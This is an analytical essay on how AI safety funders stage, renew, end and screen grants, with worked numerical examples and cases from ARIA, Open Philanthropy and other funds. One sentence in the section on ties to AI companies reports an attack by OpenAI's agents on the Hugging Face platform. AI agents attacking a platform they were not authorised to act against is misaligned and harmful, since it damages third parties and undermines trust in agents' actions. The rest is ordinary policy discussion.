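ARIA's clearest case of stopping came in a different part of the programme, where it planned to give one non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £1 million budget for that phase, about 5% of the two phases' combined cost.

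ARIA did think about harm when it designed the larger award. It cited the possible side effects of poor security and risk management, and required strong cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to make decisions about the technology in society's interest. Universities couldn't host the work directly, and for-profit companies would have had to set up a separate non-profit.

Applications closed on 1 October 2025, but ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that AI systems had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he wanted a team to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably select nobody. It hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. The chief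 executive agreed.

The two-phase design saved most of the money, but someone still had to point out that stopping was possible. The process also took work from applicants, since the call had asked for proposals of 30 to 50 pages and evidence of at least £3.6 million in outside funding. ARIA decided to stop because it expected the project to add less than it had hoped, not because it expected harm. A similar process could stop a harmful project, but ARIA's decision doesn't show how well reviewers would recognise one.

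*Safeguarded AI*, the plan Ammann published in May 2026 as the programme's new director, says that the £18 million went to a larger effort on tools for checking software and other systems. ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of funding for uses such as energy and transport, and moved its focus to cybersecurity. Teams already in the first phase could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. ARIA could redirect the second-phase money without breaking its promises to these teams.

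### Small first grants and renewals

Private foundations more often stage their funding through renewals. O'Reilly's *To Renew or Not to Renew?*, from a guide for grantmakers, says very few foundation grants last longer than four years. Most foundations keep the right to renew or decline, because nobody can predict at the start whether a project will succeed.

Funders can also learn from a small first grant. *Our grantmaking process* gives the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. Other funders doubted the value of this kind of public communication, but the Long-Term Future Fund supported him, partly to find out whether it could work. The fund's managers came to consider the grant one of their better ones and continued to support his videos, which have reached hundreds of thousands of new people.

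The first grant showed how many people the videos reached, which a funder can check within months. It would have been harder to find out whether the videos also drew talented viewers into making AI more capable. A small first payment also limits the funder's spending more reliably than any harm the project does.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy mostly learned about its grants through light check-ins, which Davis describes as informal phone calls about every six months to discuss progress, problems and next steps. Staff recorded "updates", which changed how much impact they expected, and "lessons" about how to give. They also recorded impact, which they defined to include making the world worse. But they rarely saw clear success or failure during a single grant, especially in policy and field-building.

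Davis didn't think closely tracking each grant was very informative when most were long shots. A fund that stops funding every project that hasn't succeeded yet will end many promising ones, so it has to assess separately whether a project has become more likely to do harm.

A fund should also rank a project's second payment separately from its first. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Open Philanthropy describes ranking about 18 months of past grants. It sometimes ranked parts of the same grant separately, since the first $1 million might be much more valuable than the next. Open Philanthropy divided these grants by amount rather than by time, but a fund can compare a project's next payment with new proposals in the same way.

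### Exit grants

An exit grant is a final payment that gives a grantee time to find other donors, shrink or close. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) announced $5.16 million for the center, a research and advocacy group, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) recorded another $4.03 million five months later. The exit grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023), was $1.87 million, enough for about a year of operating support.

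Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* describes a smaller payment of $423,500 for policy research and advocacy on AI safety. Neither exit grant is evidence that the funder considered the work harmful, since funders also end their support because their priorities change or other donors are better placed to help.

A funder can also end a programme by handing it to another organisation. Open Philanthropy closed its funding programme for university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building organisation. It wanted to move its small grants programmes to other organisations where possible and thought Kairos had a strong team. Such a handover keeps useful work going, but it wouldn't reduce any harm the groups were doing.

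An exit grant makes sense when the work is good but no longer the funder's best option. If the funder believes the work is harmful, a year of general support would pay for another year of harm. The funder could instead limit the last payment to staff salaries during a job search and the cost of securing data or correcting misleading publications. That would treat the staff fairly without paying for another campaign.

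### When renewals become automatic

Staging a grant makes little difference if the fund always makes the second payment. An investigator who has worked with a team for a year may find it hard to withhold that payment. In the example of the two halves, a fund that ignores two thirds of alarms gains only 0.18 points from staging instead of 0.55.

Open Philanthropy's streamlined renewals, as Davis describes them, are a partial remedy. Investigators could skip one of the early approval steps, but they had to try to answer the questions they had raised the first time and score their own predictions. They also decided whether the strategy needed to change. A fund worried that a project might backfire could add a question about harm and have someone other than the investigator judge the answer.

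A thorough review of every renewal would take time that grantmakers may not have. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

A grantmaker who moves $30 million a year moves about $130,000 each working day. Suppose the project in the example costs $200,000, other grants do as much good per dollar, and a year's delay halves their value. A one-day review then loses about 1.3 points by delaying other grants and gains only 0.55. For projects with the same balance of benefit and harm, a one-day review is worthwhile only if the project's budget is above roughly $475,000. For a grantmaker who moves $100 million a year, the threshold is about $1.6 million.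 Smaller grants may still deserve a full review if their possible harm is unusually large.

### Keeping good staff

Short grants can drive away the people a project most needs. A researcher with another job offer may not wait to find out whether her salary will continue after six months. If there is a 20% chance that she leaves before the review, and the second half would achieve nothing without her but could still do the same harm, the expected loss is about 0.63 points, which is more than the expected gain from staging the payments.

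One way to avoid this is ARIA's arrangement, which awards funding for the whole period and reviews the work after a year, so a team can plan to continue unless the review goes badly. The fund can also promise several months' pay if it ends the grant early, which works like an exit grant agreed in advance. This makes stopping more expensive but may attract people who would refuse a six-month contract.

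Advance payments help small teams that are confident of passing every review but can't pay their staff while they wait for reimbursement. The exception in AISI's terms allows only one advance payment.

### Keeping bad news visible

If an alarm costs a grantee half its budget, the grantee has a strong reason to hide the alarm. In the two-half example, hiding half of the true alarms cuts the gain from staging from 0.55 points to 0.10. An honest grantee may also lose its funding while a less honest one keeps it.

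ARIA's newer cybersecurity projects have an independent check. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, plans projects in eight-week cycles. Teams spend six weeks building software and proving that it has certain security properties. A separate "red team" then spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing a new target with ARIA's approval.

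The red team can watch development throughout, and no organisation can be both builder and red team. The red team has to document its attacks and provide evidence that others can reproduce, so a builder can't hide a failure by leaving it out of its report. Testing and review take up a quarter of each cycle, but they should also improve the software, so not all of that time is overhead from staging.

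This works because trying to break into software gives a quick and fairly clear answer. For a policy campaign, an outsider would have to interview legislators or check their votes, and might still disagree with the campaign about who caused a change. The fund can also make it easier for a grantee to be honest by paying it to change direction when it reports a problem early. ARIA's gates allow a change of direction, so reporting a problem needn't end the project.

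### When another funder steps in

A grantee that loses its second payment can ask another funder for the money. If another funder would make the payment 60% of the time, stopping prevents only 40% of the expected harm, and the gain from staging falls from 0.55 points to 0.22. The original fund still saves its money, but the second funder has less to spend on better projects.

The first fund can warn the others, as it would about a rejected applicant. Several funders can also agree at the start to make their payments depend on the same review. ARIA's terms for the cancelled £18 million award were similar. Applicants needed pledges worth at least 20% of ARIA's funding, and donors could make those pledges conditional on ARIA making the award, which left them free to withdraw if ARIA refused.

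## Too cautious or not cautious enough

Reviews, vetoes and staged payments stop some good projects along with the harmful ones. Unless a funder gets better at telling the two apart, funding fewer harmful projects usually means rejecting more good ones, and vice versa.

Funders hear about harmful grants more often than about good projects they rejected. A harmful grant may lead to a scandal or a bad law that people link to the funder. A good project that is turned down usually never happens, so the funder discovers the mistake only if someone else pays for the project and it goes well.

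Grantmakers have a personal reason to be careful, since colleagues may blame them if a grant leads to a scandal but rarely blame them for rejecting a proposal. But fear of blame doesn't protect against every kind of harm. If a funded project produces a training method that brings advanced AI a week closer, nobody is likely to trace that week back to the grant.

### What four filters do

A proposal may have to get past an investigator, a vote, a legal and reputational check, and an outside reviewer. Suppose each of these filters passes 80% of good projects and 50% of harmful ones, and they make their mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 applicants, 850 are good and 150 are harmful. The last column shows how large the average harm must be, compared with the average benefit, for adding that filter to be worthwhile:

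| Number of filters | Good projects that pass | Harmful projects that pass | Harmful share | Harm ÷ benefit needed to justify this filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | 150 | 15% | – |
| 1 | 680 | 75 | 9.9% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 544 | 38 | 6.4% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 435 | 19 | 4.1% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 348 | 9 | 2.6% | 9.3 |

Together, the four filters stop 141 harmful projects but also reject 502 good ones, or 59%. Using them is better than funding everyone only if the average harm is more than about 3.6 times the average benefit (502 ÷ 141).

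The fourth filter is much harder to justify than the first, because few harmful projects are left by then. It rejects 87 good projects to stop about 9 harmful ones. If each good project adds 1 point and each harmful one subtracts 5, the total is 100 points with no filters, 357 with two and 301 with four. A fund that compared its four filters only with having none would conclude that they work, and miss that two would work better.

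These figures assume the fund has enough money for every project that passes. If it can make only 200 grants and picks them at random from the projects that pass, it funds about 170 good and 30 harmful projects with no filters, and about 195 good and 5 harmful ones with four filters. It would have turned away most of the good projects anyway, so the main drawback of the filters is the staff time they take. Heavy screening does more harm when the fund has more money than good projects to spend it on, because it would otherwise have funded the good projects that the filters reject.

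As with votes, shared mistakes change the results. If all four reviewers pass and reject the same projects, they have the same effect as one reviewer. The fund then loses only 20% of the good projects, but 9.9% of the projects it passes are harmful, rather than the 2.6% it expects.

The results are worse if the reviewers share a blind spot, so that a harmful project that fools one of them fools all four, but they reject good projects for unrelated reasons. One dislikes the budget, another distrusts the founder's politics, and a third worries about the press. Half of the harmful projects then pass, but only 41% of the good ones do. The harmful share rises from 15% of applications to almost 18% of grants. The fund is both too cautious and not cautious enough, because it rejects most good projects and still funds a larger share of harmful ones than it would by choosing at random.

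### The case that funders are too cautious

In 2025, Coefficient Giving argued that AI safety was badly underfunded relative to the risk. It estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reducing climate risk in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as to AI safety and security in 2024. It also said it could typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

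If that is right, some very good projects were going unfunded. A project with three times the expected benefit of the next-best grant could lose two thirds of that benefit to expected harm and still be as good as that grant. But Coefficient was trying to recruit donors, and it didn't publish the calculation behind its multiple or say whether it allowed for harm. The comparison with climate also doesn't show that the next AI safety project would be good. The shortage of money has probably eased since then, because Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

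#### Slow decisions

Coefficient has admitted it was slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already making grants in that area. Favaloro, who worked on Coefficient's technical safety grants, blamed the delay on a shortage of grantmakers. Caution about harm didn't cause the delay, though the field may have lost good projects because of it.

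The Long-Term Future Fund had a similar problem, and its slow decisions weren't necessarily careful. When Asya Bergal stepped down as chair, she reported that the median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 had waited 29 days for an answer. The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, and its managers generally worked on them for 3 to 10 hours a week. By then, only one manager looked at most applications, with Bergal providing a second opinion.

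#### Reputation and unexplained rejections

In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It also chose not to enter others, including research on whether AI systems could be moral patients. It wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz described non-financial burdens, such as anxiety about retribution for political work. By October 2025, Good Ventures was open to funding work on AI moral patienthood and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy.

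None of these reasons implies that a rejected project would do harm, but other funders who hear about the rejection may assume that it would. Suppose a funder rejects 50% of harmful projects and 20% of good ones for fear of harm, then rejects 60% of the rest for other reasons. If 15% of proposed projects are harmful, another funder who learns only that a project was rejected should raise its probability of harm from 15% to about 17%, or to about 31% if they also learn that the reason was fear of harm.

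Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient, made a similar point shortly after the 2024 US elections. He said that his organisation declines most opportunities, for many reasons, and that people cannot tell from a rejection alone which reason applied. Most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often, he said, a project was good but a better fit for another donor, and his team regularly recommended such projects to more than 20 other donors.

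Critics had complained that Good Ventures' limits were keeping conservative groups out of AI policy. Muehlhauser replied that millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but years of searching had turned up only a few promising projects that met his team's standard. One critic answered that founders have little reason to start groups they expect nobody to fund. If so, some of the projects lost to caution never applied, and a count of rejections would miss them.

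#### Too little advocacy

The head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that shut down after failing to raise enough money, estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He thought this was backwards, because good proposals need people to draft them as bills and persuade legislators to pass them. He was a rejected grant applicant, so he had a stake in the argument, but the imbalance could still be real.

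Muehlhauser said he spent mostly on training people and producing basic knowledge because he was uncertain how large the risks are, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. That is at least partly caution about whether advocacy would help or do harm. Even so, he considers the AI companies' precautions inadequate and thinks substantial regulation is needed. He also said that his grantees often disagree with one another and sometimes campaign for nearly opposite policies.

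Funding both sides of a debate limits the damage if one side is wrong, but it can waste money. If two groups would each move a bill 5 points in opposite directions, paying for both leaves it where it started. Grants for research and training avoid this problem but may leave nobody to act on the findings. Muehlhauser has called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, though he credits most of the concrete progress so far to people working behind the scenes.

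### The case that funders are not cautious enough

A grantmaker's job is to make grants. Open Philanthropy said that it had historically focused on finding enough outstanding opportunities to meet Good Ventures' spending targets. In a 2026 letter about its plans to grow, Coefficient Giving worried about losing its ability to make big decisions quickly. A funder can easily check whether it met a spending target but can't count the harm it prevented by declining a grant, which encourages action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing.

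Lack of time makes it harder for grantmakers to judge the risk of harm. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) says he worked well beyond the required hours as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and 2025. He still could not seriously investigate every exciting application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He also saw more strong applications than the 2025 round could support. The round could therefore have approved a harmful project that recommenders lacked the time to investigate properly, even while it rejected good ones for lack of money.

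Harm from a bad grant mostly falls on people who had no say in it. Suppose a project has an expected benefit of 20 points and an expected harm of 30. If the grantmaker gets credit for half of the benefit but blame for only a tenth of the harm, the project looks like a gain of 7 points to the grantmaker but is a loss of 10 for the world. Even an unselfish grantmaker may underestimate the harm, because news of it will arrive later and less often than news of the benefits.

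#### A small circle

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes a field with a few wealthy donors and an unusually strong common culture, which critics have called a near-monoculture. The head of the Center for AI Policy looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff of five large funders and found almost nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund was sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision. In such a field, several reviewers might all overlook the same problem.

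The donors' wealth is correlated too. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked a possible $40 billion a year in new money to two companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. If he is right, several funders' budgets would grow together in a boom and shrink together in a crash.

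#### Ties to AI companies

Early support included an investment in Anthropic as well as the $30 million grant to OpenAI. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz joined Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025. Earlier that year, they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy, and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no stake in OpenAI. They now can't personally profit from the Anthropic shares, but the amount they can give away still depends partly on the company's success.

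Campos and Schiff think close ties with the industry may make it harder to fund projects that AI companies would see as hostile. But Muehlhauser said that several of his grantees regularly criticise the leading companies, and that organisations his team has supported propose policies that nearly all of those companies oppose. Coefficient also funds Redwood Research, which investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. These examples show that funders with such ties can still support critics, but we can't tell from them how many critical projects the funders turned down.

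#### The comparison with established philanthropy

The head of the Center for AI Policy had spent five years helping run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. Every application got a score under a written rubric, which gave housing programmes up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as they had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the parts that nobody could measure directly, and the organisers averaged their ratings and published the results.

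He found nothing like this at the large AI safety funders. Open Philanthropy published criteria for its governance grants but assessed applications "holistically". When he asked a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund about formal criteria, the manager doubted that any functional fund had them. Another manager had suggested scoring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgement.

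A grantmaker objected that grantees would game any published target, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The critic replied that a rubric can also include the quality of the meetings, and that the funder can overrule the total score if it explains why. He estimated that half a percent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants would pay for at least two full-time staff to work on rubrics.

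The comparison is weaker for harm. A housing programme that fills clean beds has almost certainly helped someone, but a campaign can score well on a rubric, or meet a milestone, by succeeding at something harmful. The rubric would need a separate line for the probability and size of harm, and the judges would have to guess at both. But if they wrote their guesses down, the fund could see whether it treats similar dangers alike, and could check the guesses later.

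### Evidence that could settle the argument

#### Reasons for rejection

No large AI safety funder seems to publish how many applicants it rejects for fear of harm. The leader of one rejected group, the Center for AI Policy, published the replies it received from funders. Open Philanthropy doubted the group's political skills and thought its impact didn't meet an especially high bar for lobbying organisations. Longview said the group was doing good work but that there were more promising opportunities than Longview's donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection, and Macroscopic Ventures, another AI safety funder, gave no reason.

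One recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund preferred other policy groups, and another mainly deferred to people in Washington. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers came closest to raising a worry about harm, in a conversation a year after the fund rejected the group. He feared that the group blurred the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone, and that it might give up honesty for influence. The funders may have been wrong to reject the group, but their replies are little evidence that they were too afraid of a backfire.

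#### Reviews of past grants

The most useful public review is Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which covers 23 grants at least two years after the fund approved them:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
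| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. The figure would be 74% if all six unclear grants had done so too. Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

Sempere's review doesn't show whether the fund was careful enough, because it has no category for harm. The $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos is in the top group, and his average views grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. But a harmful project that achieved its goals would also have been placed in the top group. Sempere relied mainly on quick internet searches, and he left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

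A sample of 23 grants would also be too small. Even if a perfect reviewer found no harmful ones among them, the true rate of harmful grants could plausibly be as high as 12%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 grants, or 600 if the reviewer spots only half of the harmful ones. The Long-Term Future Fund's record of more than 820 grants would be large enough to estimate the rate, though not the size of the harm.

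Such a review would be awkward to publish. Sempere kept most of his assessments private to protect grantees, as Jonas Vollmer had done with the fund's weaker grants. Bergal also stopped requiring detailed public reports, and let some grants go unreported, because she prioritized making more good grants over contributing to public knowledge. An outsider could publish only the totals, including how many grants probably did harm and what kind of harm, without naming anyone.

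#### What happened to rejected applicants

Sempere's review doesn't cover rejected applicants. Favaloro offers a little evidence about missed opportunities. When Open Philanthropy looked for technical safety projects it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund ones it found. This suggests it wasn't turning away large numbers of them. But Open Philanthropy was using its own standards, so its search could have missed the same projects that its usual process misses.

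A better test would follow projects that a fund rejected specifically for fear of harm. Suppose 40 of 100 such projects go ahead with other money, and an outside reviewer later judges that 36 did good and 4 did harm. Rejecting those 40 was right only if the average harm was more than nine times the average benefit. The test would probably make the fund look more cautious than it was, since the other 60 may have gone unfunded because they were more dangerous, but it would still be better evidence than either side has now.

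### Visible harms and diffuse ones

Both sides could be right about different kinds of harm. A fund may give too much weight to visible harms that can be blamed on someone, such as a scandal or a partisan fight. It may give too little weight to harms that have many causes and are spread thinly over many people, such as faster AI progress, false reassurance and graduates who drift into capabilities jobs.

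Suppose a fund counts visible harm at twice its true size and diffuse harm at a quarter of it:

| Grant | Expected benefit | True expected harm | True total | Harm as the fund counts it | Fund's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outspoken policy group | 4 | 1 (visible) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| New training method | 4 | 3 (diffuse) | 1 | 0.75 | 3.25 |

The fund picks the training method, although the policy group would do three times as much good. Telling the fund to be more cautious in general wouldn't correct this mistake, because even if it doubled both of its harm figures, the training method would still lead by 2.5 points to 0.

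Political sensitivity clearly affected what Good Ventures would fund, which is some evidence for this pattern. But there is also evidence against it. The ARM Fund names faster AI progress as one of its main worries. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs programmes for the AI safety community, shut down a core programme after serious doubts about whether it had done good or harm, given its opportunities to speed up AI.

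A fund could check for this bias by recording which kind of harm it was worried about each time it rejected a project over possible harm. If its published criteria treat speeding up AI as the main harm, but 45 of 50 such rejections were about scandals or politics and only 5 about speeding up AI, the fund would have good reason to re-examine the technical projects it had approved.
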